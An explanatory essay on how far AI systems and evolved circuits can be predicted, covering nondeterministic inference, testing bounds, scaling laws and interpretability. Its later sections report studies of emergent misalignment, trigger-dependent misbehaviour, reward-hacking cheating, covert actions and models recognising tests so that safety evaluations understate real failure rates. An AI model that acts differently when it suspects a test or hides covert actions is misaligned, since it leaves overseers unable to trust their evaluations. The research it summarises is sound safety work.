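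When the temperature is 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token and doesn't need the random number generator. Answers to the same prompt should then be identical, but on most commercial services they still vary.

One ingredient is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

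In the first line, the computer must store the sum of 0.1 and 10²⁰. The usual 64-bit numbers are 16,384 apart near 10²⁰, so the 0.1 is lost to rounding. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 remains. Each order gives the same result every time, but if the order changes between runs, the result can change too.

A language model's scores come from sums with thousands of terms, and rounding usually changes them only slightly. But when two tokens are almost tied for first place, a slight change can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the answer may be quite different.

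### The unrecorded variable was other people's traffic

In September 2025, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed in the post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that parallel computing is not the main cause of the changing order, although many engineers had blamed it. A graphics chip runs thousands of small calculations at once, and if each adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order can differ on every run. But a language model usually performs no additions of that kind when it computes its scores. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives the same bits every time.

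A server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes with how busy the server is. The software splits up the same sums differently for different batch sizes, to keep every part of the chip busy. The additions for one user's request can therefore happen in a different order simply because other people are using the service. According to a passage from the post that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, the same problem affects servers that run on ordinary processors or on Google's AI chips.

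Horace He's team ran a replay test on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. They gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

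Eight departures in 1,000 are easy to miss. By the formula for repeated runs, someone who checked only this point in the answer and made only 50 runs would have had a two in three chance of seeing no difference.

The team then rewrote three operations so that each request's additions happen in the same order whatever the batch size: normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network; matrix multiplication; and attention, which lets the model draw on earlier parts of the text. After the change, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is much stronger evidence than 1,000 matching answers alone, because the variation disappeared when the team removed a cause it had identified.

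The fix slows the software down. In a test with a smaller model, the standard software handled 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and a version with faster attention code took 42, about 60% longer than the original. Morph, a company that sells tools for automatic code editing, puts the overhead at about 34% in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). The slowdown probably depends a good deal on the model and the software. Morph considers variation acceptable in chat but a bug when a model edits files that a business relies on.

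Repeatable arithmetic also helps with training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, and a training program adjusts the model's weights according to how well the answers scored. If the software that generates the answers rounds differently from the training program, the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer, so the training program adjusts a slightly different model from the one that wrote it. In the team's experiment, making the arithmetic match reduced the difference in probabilities to exactly zero, and training remained stable.

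The prompt and settings alone do not determine the service's answer, so a user who knows only these can reasonably call it undetermined. An operator who also records the batches can reasonably call the same answer determined, as long as the hardware works correctly.

### When the hardware is at fault

Hardware occasionally makes mistakes without any warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. In 2021 engineers at Facebook described a processor core that gave 0 instead of 156 as the whole part of 1.1⁵³. It correctly gave 142 for 1.1⁵². Meta, Facebook's parent company, counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics chips, and attributed six of them to silent data corruption.

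Engineers could reproduce the Facebook core's error by running the same calculation on that core, so the error was not random in any useful sense. A tester who didn't know which core ran the calculation would see both correct and incorrect results and might blame chance. The unrecorded variable is the individual piece of silicon, as it was for Thompson's circuit.

Some faults are more likely to be true noise. Traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging give off alpha particles, which can flip a stored bit. If individual decays happen by chance, they are another source of real chance in an ordinary digital machine. Memory with error correction can repair a single flipped bit, so these errors rarely reach the output.

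Repeating the calculation on several machines helps separate these cases. If only one machine keeps giving the wrong answer, it is probably defective. If the error never recurs, a stray particle is a plausible cause, but so is any other brief disturbance that nobody recorded.

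## How far can an unread system be predicted from tests alone?

A tester who can't read a machine can still count its failures. The formula for replay tests, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the probability of n clean trials in a row if p is the chance of failure on each. The largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

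The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, which at a million uses a day is 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 trials are too few to establish that. The tester would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure a day. A single failure among the n trials raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

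The most dangerous machines would need impractically long tests. Aviation authorities expect a critical aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flying hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, pointed out in 1993 that nobody can establish such a rate for software by testing it. By the 3/n rule, it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

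The rule also requires independent trials that resemble real use. Suppose the 3,000 trials are a hundred slight rewordings of each of 30 questions. If the machine handles all versions of a question alike, the tester effectively has 30 trials, and the bound is 10%.

Resemblance to use matters even more. Let w be the fraction of real uses that are of a sort the tests never included. The record puts no limit on failures there, so the bound on the overall rate becomes

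(1 − w) · 3/n + w

With n = 3,000 and w = 1%, this is about 1.1%, eleven times the original figure. Tripling the number of trials lowers it only to 1.03%, so past a certain point a tester learns much more from a new kind of trial than from another thousand of the old kind.

Testing every possible input would make w zero as far as inputs go, and a program can do this for a circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers. For a circuit with 80 input pins, it would take about 38 billion years at a million inputs a second. The tester therefore has to hope that untested inputs behave like tested ones, and whether they do depends on the task. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve small multipliers by scoring them on only part of the multiplication table. The circuits did not get the rest right, even when each generation was tested on a new random selection, because each entry in the table carries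 information that the others lack. Evolved image classifiers have done much better on unseen cases, probably because images contain a lot of redundancy.

### The radio that passed for an oscillator

A tester can list a machine's inputs, but its surroundings are harder to list, as Paul Layzell found when he tried to evolve an oscillator. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports that some runs produced a radio instead.

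Layzell plugged ten transistors into a board of electronic switches, and a genetic algorithm set the switches. The target was a steady 25 kHz oscillation without any capacitors. Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so a score for frequency alone could not guide the search. Layzell also rewarded stronger output, even if it was only noise. Each test took 20 readings over two thousandths of a second. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target.

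Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency jumped about. They were amplifying radio waves from the computers in the laboratory rather than oscillating stably themselves, and the waves happened to be steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. The circuit board's metal tracks served as an aerial, connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the non-oscillating circuits, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close.

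A tester could have run one of these circuits a million times in that room and calculated a very tight bound, but the bound would have been useless in a building without computers. All the trials shared a condition that nobody had noticed, so the tester would have set w to zero in the formula above when it was actually large.

Bird and Layzell report several other dependencies of this kind. One circuit worked only while the oscilloscope was attached, because it used the instrument as a path to ground. Some of the real oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite good power supplies and heavy filtering. If Layzell reloaded the configuration, the circuit worked whether the iron was on or off, but it failed if he set the switches in a different order. Apparently it needed a starting condition, perhaps a stored charge, that only one switching order produced.

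Layzell identified these dependencies without fully understanding the circuits, by unplugging the oscilloscope, seeing what happened and plugging it back in. Behavioural testing is good at confirming a dependence once somebody suspects it, but the dependence on the soldering iron was discovered because someone happened to unplug it.

### Testing on more than one chip

To predict how untested chips will behave, the n in the 3/n rule also has to count chips rather than measurements. Whitley and colleagues ran their hand-made ring of cells on four chips, and its frequency differed by nearly 6% across them, although the researchers had let each chip warm up and kept the room at 20 °C and 45% humidity. Someone who measured one of those chips for a year would know its frequency extremely well but would know almost nothing about the next chip's.

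Four chips are enough for a rough forecast. Their mean frequency is 9.58 MHz, with a standard deviation of 0.23 MHz. If the frequencies of such chips follow a bell curve, a fifth chip should fall between about 8.7 and 10.4 MHz, with 95% confidence. This range is three times as wide as the observed spread because the sample is so small. Measuring ten more chips would probably narrow it, but measuring the same four again would not.

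Evolution makes the problem worse, because a search that scores circuits on one chip in one room does not favour circuits that also work elsewhere. Thompson (1997) planned to score every candidate on about ten chips under different conditions, which he hoped would fix this. The chips would work in parallel, so the search would be no slower. He conceded that no rig could produce every combination of conditions, but he thought a rig could still make a general solution easier for evolution to find than a specialised one.

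In *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, Thompson (1998) continued the search from the final population of the tone experiment, using the Evolvatron, a rig he built with five chips. The circuit had to tolerate a list of conditions called an "operational envelope", which covered temperature, supply voltage, differences in manufacture and packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output and the position on the chip. A degree of robustness evolved in four cases out of five.

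*Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) describes a later version of the experiment, in which evolution could use or ignore a 6 MHz clock signal. The evolved circuit used it. Surprisingly, an ordinary digital simulation reproduced the real circuit's behaviour exactly, whereas no simulation had ever made the 1996 circuit work. The experimenters had not asked for a digital design, but presumably circuits that relied on fine details of the silicon did badly on five different chips, and the one that survived could be described well enough in zeros and ones. It still produced many transient signals that a designer would have avoided, so it was easier to simulate than to read.

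Robustness of this kind extends only to the range of conditions tested during evolution. Adrian Stoica's group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory took circuits that failed at extreme temperatures and evolved them further at those temperatures. The circuits recovered, but many then worked less well at ordinary temperatures, where they had worked perfectly before but were no longer being tested.

Newer work applied the same lesson to robots. In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, Garvie, Flascher and colleagues evolved transistor circuits that steered a small robot using a poor camera. During evolution, the real chip controlled a simulated robot, and the researchers added sensor and motor noise at levels measured on the real robot. The controllers then worked on the real robot without further adjustment. In separate experiments, the researchers evolved controllers that could work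 in several areas of the chip instead of one. In both cases they knew which differences between test and use mattered, and they built those differences into the test.

### Forecasting a model before it exists

Developers of language models want to forecast the behaviour of a system they have not yet trained, using smaller ones they have. For one quantity this works remarkably well. The loss of a language model measures its average error: it is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the losses of over 400 models with the formula

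L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. Such a formula is a scaling law. The constant 1.69 stands for the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can remove.

For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Doubling the number of weights would lower the loss by less than 0.02. Researchers at Epoch AI later found that the formula's constants fit the original data less well than they should, so the second decimal place is somewhat uncertain, but many laboratories have found the same smooth downward curve. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

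These forecasts don't require knowing what any weight does. They resemble forecasts of radioactive decay in a sample, where the overall rate is regular although individual decays are not.

A steady improvement in the average can look like a sudden jump on a particular task, though. Suppose a task requires ten tokens in a row to be right, and the model gets each one right with probability p. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the probability of success, p¹⁰, rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported jumps in ability come from this sort of all-or-nothing scoring. If so, a forecaster who measures p can predict the jumps, but must choose the task in advance and know what to measure.

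Some trends in test results reverse. In the "hindsight neglect" test, a person loses a bet that was worth taking given the odds, and the model has to judge whether taking it was the right decision. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones because they judged the decision by its outcome. GPT-4 got nearly all the questions right, so extending the earlier trend would have given the wrong prediction.

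Rare behaviour also barely changes average loss. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in 100,000 answers, those answers have no visible effect on the average.

### Failures too rare to turn up in a test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. The 3/n rule uses only whether each trial failed, but a language model also produces probabilities. For each query, the researchers estimate an elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific text, they can calculate p by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so they can measure a chance of one in a billion without drawing a billion answers. If the behaviour can take many forms, they draw repeated answers and count how many show it.

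Most queries have a negligible p, and the danger lies in the few with the highest. The researchers transform each p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and find that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above ψ falls roughly along a straight line. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of floods and record temperatures, gives a reason to expect this for a wide range of distributions. They fit the line to the worst queries in a small test and extend it.

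On a straight line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to the highest expected ψ, and so multiplies ln p by the same factor. In an invented example, the worst query in a hundred has p = 10⁻⁹ and the worst in a thousand has p = 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the line is extended, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

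| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.017 |

A tester who sent a thousand queries and read one answer to each would almost certainly see nothing wrong. The forecast is that a million queries would include at least one that produces the behaviour about once every 60 times it is sent.

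Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on dangerous chemical instructions and power-seeking actions, among other behaviours. The forecasts were useful for up to a thousand times as many queries as the test contained, and in one set of experiments 86% of them came within a factor of ten of the true risk. A tenfold error is the difference between 100 failures a day and 1,000, so the forecasts are too imprecise to treat as measurements. They are still much better than the bare bound, which after a thousand clean answers is the same whether the true rate is one failure in 400 or one in a billion.

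The method assumes that test queries come from the same source as real ones. It uses a sample of ordinary queries to forecast how bad the worst of a million such queries will be. If users start to use the model in new ways, or if someone trains it further, the forecast may no longer apply.

### Narrow training, broad change

Further training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and gives no warning. The examples contained nothing about ethics, people or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were what the researchers called misaligned, such as claims that AI should enslave humans or harmful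 advice to someone who was bored. The original model gave no such answers.

Before publishing, the team showed other researchers who work on such models a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, even though they could draw on every earlier test of GPT-4o.

In one control experiment, the code was just as insecure, but the user had asked for it for a class on computer security, and the broad effect disappeared. A tester who compared only the code in the two training sets could not have told which one was dangerous. In another, the training examples contained insecure code only when a certain marker appeared in the prompt. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the marker and less than 0.1% of the time without it. In 3,000 tests without the marker,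 a tester would expect fewer than three misaligned answers and might well see none.

Later work has partly explained the effect. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models, some with as few as half a billion weights, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips. In a follow-up, they could train a model to give bad medical advice and stay normal otherwise only by adding a penalty for changes outside medicine. Without the penalty, the model learned to behave badly in general, which fitted the examples more efficiently. Researchers at OpenAI linked the effect to features inside the trained models that are associated with unpleasant characters in the training text. On this account, the examples strengthen the model's tendency to act as the type of character who would write them, and the model then answers other questions as that character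 too.

This explains the result for the security class, because a helpful teacher writes such code too. It also fits an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks became misaligned more broadly, but most of the broader misalignment disappeared if the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable in that setting.

Given that account, developers can now test for the effect after any narrow training, and they should, but they couldn't have known to do so from the earlier test record. A clean record also applies to only one version of a model. Each further round of training resets the count of trials to nearly zero, unless someone has reason to think the change was harmless.

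### When a model can recognise a test

Thompson's circuit worked the same way whether or not anyone was scoring it. But language models can respond to signs in a prompt that they are being tested, and test prompts often contain them, such as a scenario that is too neat or a temptation that is too convenient.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from 61 datasets. Given one random example of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for random guessing.

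In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that recognising a test changed a model's behaviour. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from its users, and the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that such reasoning itself lowered the rate. Part of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

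The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment. When Apollo examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, it found no glaring misbehaviour, but the model remarked so often that it was in a test that Apollo did not think the results were much evidence either way. Counts of such remarks probably understate how often models recognise tests, because a model may respond to the signs of a test without writing anything about them.

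A little algebra shows how much damage this does to the 3/n rule. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability b when it does not take the situation for a test, and never when it does. Let q be the share of tests that it takes for tests, and r the share of real uses that it wrongly takes for tests. Then

failure rate in tests = b(1 − q)

failure rate in use = b(1 − r)

so the rate in use is (1 − r)/(1 − q) times the rate in tests. With q = 95% and r = 5%, this factor is 19. Three thousand clean tests then allow a failure rate in use of 1.9% instead of 0.1%. If q reaches 100%, the tests set no limit on b at all. This is the worst case, since it assumes that the model behaves perfectly in every test it recognises. No one has shown that a current model does so. Still, the tester can't read b off the test record, and q tends to rise as models improve.

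Testers can lower q by building tests from real conversations or by checking records of actual use. Both methods help more with everyday behaviour than with rare, high-stakes situations, which testers have to stage because they don't want to wait for real ones.

### Enough for which purposes?

People have good reasons to trust some things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they still lack a complete account of how general anaesthesia works. They relied on records of outcomes in similar patients. For a language model that sorts support emails, counting its mistakes on a few thousand real emails gives better evidence than any theory of its weights. Since mistakes also do little harm there, insisting on an explanation would be a waste of effort.

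The opposing case starts from the term w. Trials give no information about conditions they left out, however many are run, and in the worst examples nobody knew that a condition was missing. Layzell didn't know that his circuits were picking up signals from the computers. The researchers in Betley's survey had no reason to connect insecure code with the enslavement of humanity.

An operator can also shrink w by limiting use to what the tests covered. If the owner of Thompson's evolved circuit kept it on its original chip in a box held at 31 °C, the test record would be a fair guide to its behaviour, whatever stores the pulse length. Engineers do the same with every component that has a rated temperature. This is much harder for a chatbot open to the public, because users choose the inputs and some of them are looking for failures. If one prompt in ten million gets past a safeguard, random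 users will rarely find it, but an attacker who varies a prompt by computer may find it in an afternoon and can then use it every time. Even with an accurate failure rate from random testing, the operator could predict very little about that attacker.

Behavioural evidence is strongest where a system has many similar uses, errors do little harm, and the operator can maintain these conditions. It is weak for a system that meets new situations, changes with each round of training, or responds to the test itself. More trials don't solve these problems, because prediction also requires a reason to believe that the untested cases are like the tested ones, and test results alone don't provide one.

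## What does reading the mechanism add to prediction?

Thompson's circuit and a language model are hard to read for different reasons. Someone who copied all 1,800 of the circuit's configuration bits would still lack part of its mechanism, because the chip stored the length of a pulse in some physical property that the bits do not record. A copy of a language model's weights and program, by contrast, lets anyone inspect every number the network computes, but nobody can explain what the billions of weights do together.

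Someone with a copy of a model can find out how it will answer a given prompt by running it, and no explanation of its mechanism would predict that answer better. But nobody can run every prompt, so an explanation improves prediction if it covers many prompts at once or points to a kind of failure that no tester had thought of.

### The same methods on a chip and on a network

Researchers who study networks use much the same methods as Thompson and Layzell did in 1999.

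| On the evolved circuit | On a neural network |
|---|---|
| Clamp a cell at 0 or 1 | Ablation: fix a neuron or weight at a constant value |
| Route an internal signal to an outside pin | Record the activations, the numbers that the units produce, and train a probe on them |
| Simulate the logic, or rebuild it from other chips | Train a more readable substitute for the network |
| Go back to ancestors in the evolutionary run | Go back to checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training |

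A network is easier to measure than the evolved circuit, because reading a number from a computer's memory changes nothing, while routing a signal to a pin sometimes stopped the circuit. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover a fact from the activations, such as whether the prompt is in French. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the network may not use it, so researchers often follow with ablation.

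Ablation is a little harder to interpret on a neural network than on a chip. A logic signal is normally either 0 or 1, but a neuron's output can take many values and may rarely be zero. If setting it to zero lowers performance, the cause could be the unusual value rather than the lost information, so many researchers fix the neuron at its average value instead.

Thompson and Layzell learned something because their substitutes failed to tell the pulses apart. Network researchers make substitutes that are easier to read than the original, and then have to check that the original works the same way.

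### A network that adds by turning a circle

Researchers have explained some small networks almost completely. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known case, a network trained to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, a very small version of the kind of network behind chatbots. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112.

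The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and compares the result with every possible answer. For numbers a and b and modulus p, it scores each answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where k is a whole number called the frequency. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of full turns, and here that happens only when c is a + b modulo p. With p = 5, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4, the correct answer is 2, because 7 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5.

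| Answer c | a + b − c | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.81 |

The network's first layer supplies the sines and cosines of the two angles separately. Later layers combine them using the angle addition formula, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, without ever computing a + b as an ordinary number.

With p = 113 and a single frequency, the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer would score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. A wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at another. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6.

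The explanation predicts what should happen if someone interferes with the network, and the researchers tested several of these predictions:

- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse. Removing any other frequency did no harm.
- Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful clutter.
- Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas of the kind the explanation calls for raised the loss by only 3%, and the network still got every answer right that it had before.
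- Ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, should carry the whole result. When the researchers blocked those ten, the loss rose to 5.27. Guessing at random gives 4.73.

The third test is especially convincing. If the machine still works after someone replaces a part with a formula, then somebody knows what the part does, whereas clamping shows only that the part matters.

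This work wasn't needed to predict the network's answers, though, since a computer can run all 12,769 sums in a moment. The explanation was more useful for understanding the training. The network quickly got all its training sums right, but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it rather suddenly learned those too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Someone who watched only the test results would have seen almost no change for thousands of passes.

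Nanda and colleagues later measured how well the network did at each stage of training using only the five frequencies it ended up with. The mechanism had formed gradually between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400. The jump came afterwards, while training was removing the memorised answers. This explains the jump well in hindsight, but the measure requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use, and the researchers say they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

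They found broadly the same mechanism in networks of other sizes and with other prime numbers. But according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), later researchers obtained qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task by changing the training settings. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), researchers were still working out how these frequencies emerge from random starting weights. An explanation of one network is therefore only a hypothesis about another, even if both give the same answers.

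### A chip that engineers fully understand

The modular-addition network does one task, and its makers knew what it was. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried similar methods on a machine that does many things, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers and game consoles. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections, accurately enough for a simulation to run old video games. Engineering students learn that such a processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then changes its stored values or exchanges data with the outside. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would recover that account.

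"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing each of a chip's transistors in turn and checking whether three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. These 385 belong to simple, general parts, such as circuits that add numbers, which some of the games needed and others did not. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needed is therefore not specialized for Donkey Kong.

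Other methods had similar problems. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though none had a direct role in setting it. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions found some real connections but missed others. A method that summarises all the activity in a few components correctly identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but this falls far short of explaining how the processor carries out a program.

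By running the simulation, the researchers could perfectly predict the effect of any damage to the chip. They also had unlimited data, but their analysis still did not explain the chip.

The test was rather harsh, since the games were only starting up, with nobody playing. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. This fits the successful cases, since Thompson and Layzell made progress when they sent their circuit one pulse at a time, and Nanda and colleagues studied a network with a single task. A general-purpose chatbot is more like the processor running games.

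### Reading larger models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Single neurons in such a model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute model with 30 million "features", which more often correspond to one recognisable concept each. They could then trace which features influenced which for a given prompt.

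In one test, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the substitute model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". If the original model works this way too, replacing its representation of Texas with that of California should change the answer to Sacramento. When the researchers made this replacement, the original model answered "Sacramento".

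The experiment matters because the substitute's agreement with the original is weak evidence. For each prompt, the researchers add an error term that makes up the difference between the two, which guarantees that the two agree on that prompt. They also copy, without explaining, the original's attention patterns, which determine what it uses from earlier in the text. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those examples the traced steps are a small fraction of what the model did.

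In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained networks to be readable from the start by forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, the researchers looked for the smallest part of a network that could do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those found in ordinary networks of equal overall skill. One circuit, which closes a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, has nine connections.

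Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the text so far, and produces two closing brackets if the average is high enough. But the average falls as the text gets longer, even if the number of opening brackets stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among ten tokens gives an average of 0.2, and the network correctly produces two closing brackets. If the list grows to 20 tokens with no new opening brackets, the average falls to 0.1 and the network produces only one.

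Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this error, and then found it in the complete network. They could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary networks of similar ability, although nobody had read the mechanisms of those networks.

This is probably the clearest case of understanding a mechanism improving a forecast. Thousands of error-free trials on short lists would have given no evidence about long ones. The researchers learned which untested inputs to try by reading the circuit.

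However, sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple, and working out each one by hand took about a day. They do not expect sparse networks ever to match the most capable models, and they concede that those models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

More recently, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Let h be the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one layer and one position in the text. A small change in h affects the final layer, both at that position and later. The researchers measured this effect across 1,000 prompts and averaged it to get a matrix J for each layer. Their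 "Jacobian lens" then computes

softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where W is the model's own table for turning its final state into scores for words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that h tends to make the model say, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

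Gurnee and colleagues call the set of states made up of a few such words a workspace, after a theory of how the brain shares information between its parts. When they suppressed it, the model could still write fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning.

A tester can sometimes use the lens to tell that a good result came from a model that had recognised the test, which the tester could not learn from the answers alone. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the workspace although the model had not written them. Removing those representations sometimes made the model behave harmfully when it had not done so before.

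The workspace account also led to an unusual prediction. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then training it on what it would say if interrupted should change how it acts when nobody interrupts. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when they interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when they did not interrupt it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new representations. This is good evidence for the account, because the account predicted the effect of a kind of training that no earlier tests had covered.

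The lens's inventors describe its limits. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, it gives mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and most of what the model represents lies outside the workspace. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so the basic technique isn't limited to Anthropic's models.

### Scoring explanations by their forecasts

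Most of these examples are successes that researchers selected for publication. Studies that score explanations on cases the explainer has not seen are better evidence, and their results are mixed.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short description of the places in a text where a single weight matters. To score a description, they compared the network's loss in three conditions. Let L₀ be the normal loss, L₁ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L₂ the loss when the weight acts only where the description applies. Then

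recovery = (L₁ − L₂)/(L₁ − L₀)

If the loss rises from 2.00 to 2.10 without the weight, and restoring the weight in the described places brings it down to 2.01, the recovery is 0.9. (Real effects of a single weight are far smaller.) A description must reach a recovery of at least 0.75, and restoring the weight everywhere else must recover no more than 0.25. The description may also apply to at most half of the text, because otherwise "everywhere" would meet both thresholds.

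| Network | Weights passing on the text used to write the description | Weights passing a strict test on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37% | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on the same stories | 13% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on mixed text | 12% | 0.4% |

The percentages leave out weights that are exactly zero. In the last row, judging descriptions by the text they were based on would make the network look about thirty times as readable as it is. A description that passes predicts when a weight matters, but it may not explain what the weight contributes.

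*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) gives better support for reading internals. The researchers trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks that more than one rule could solve. Networks that followed different rules could all get perfect scores on familiar inputs and still behave differently on new kinds, so testing their answers on familiar inputs could not separate them. The researchers successfully predicted which rule each network would follow on the new kinds by looking only at its attention patterns on familiar inputs.

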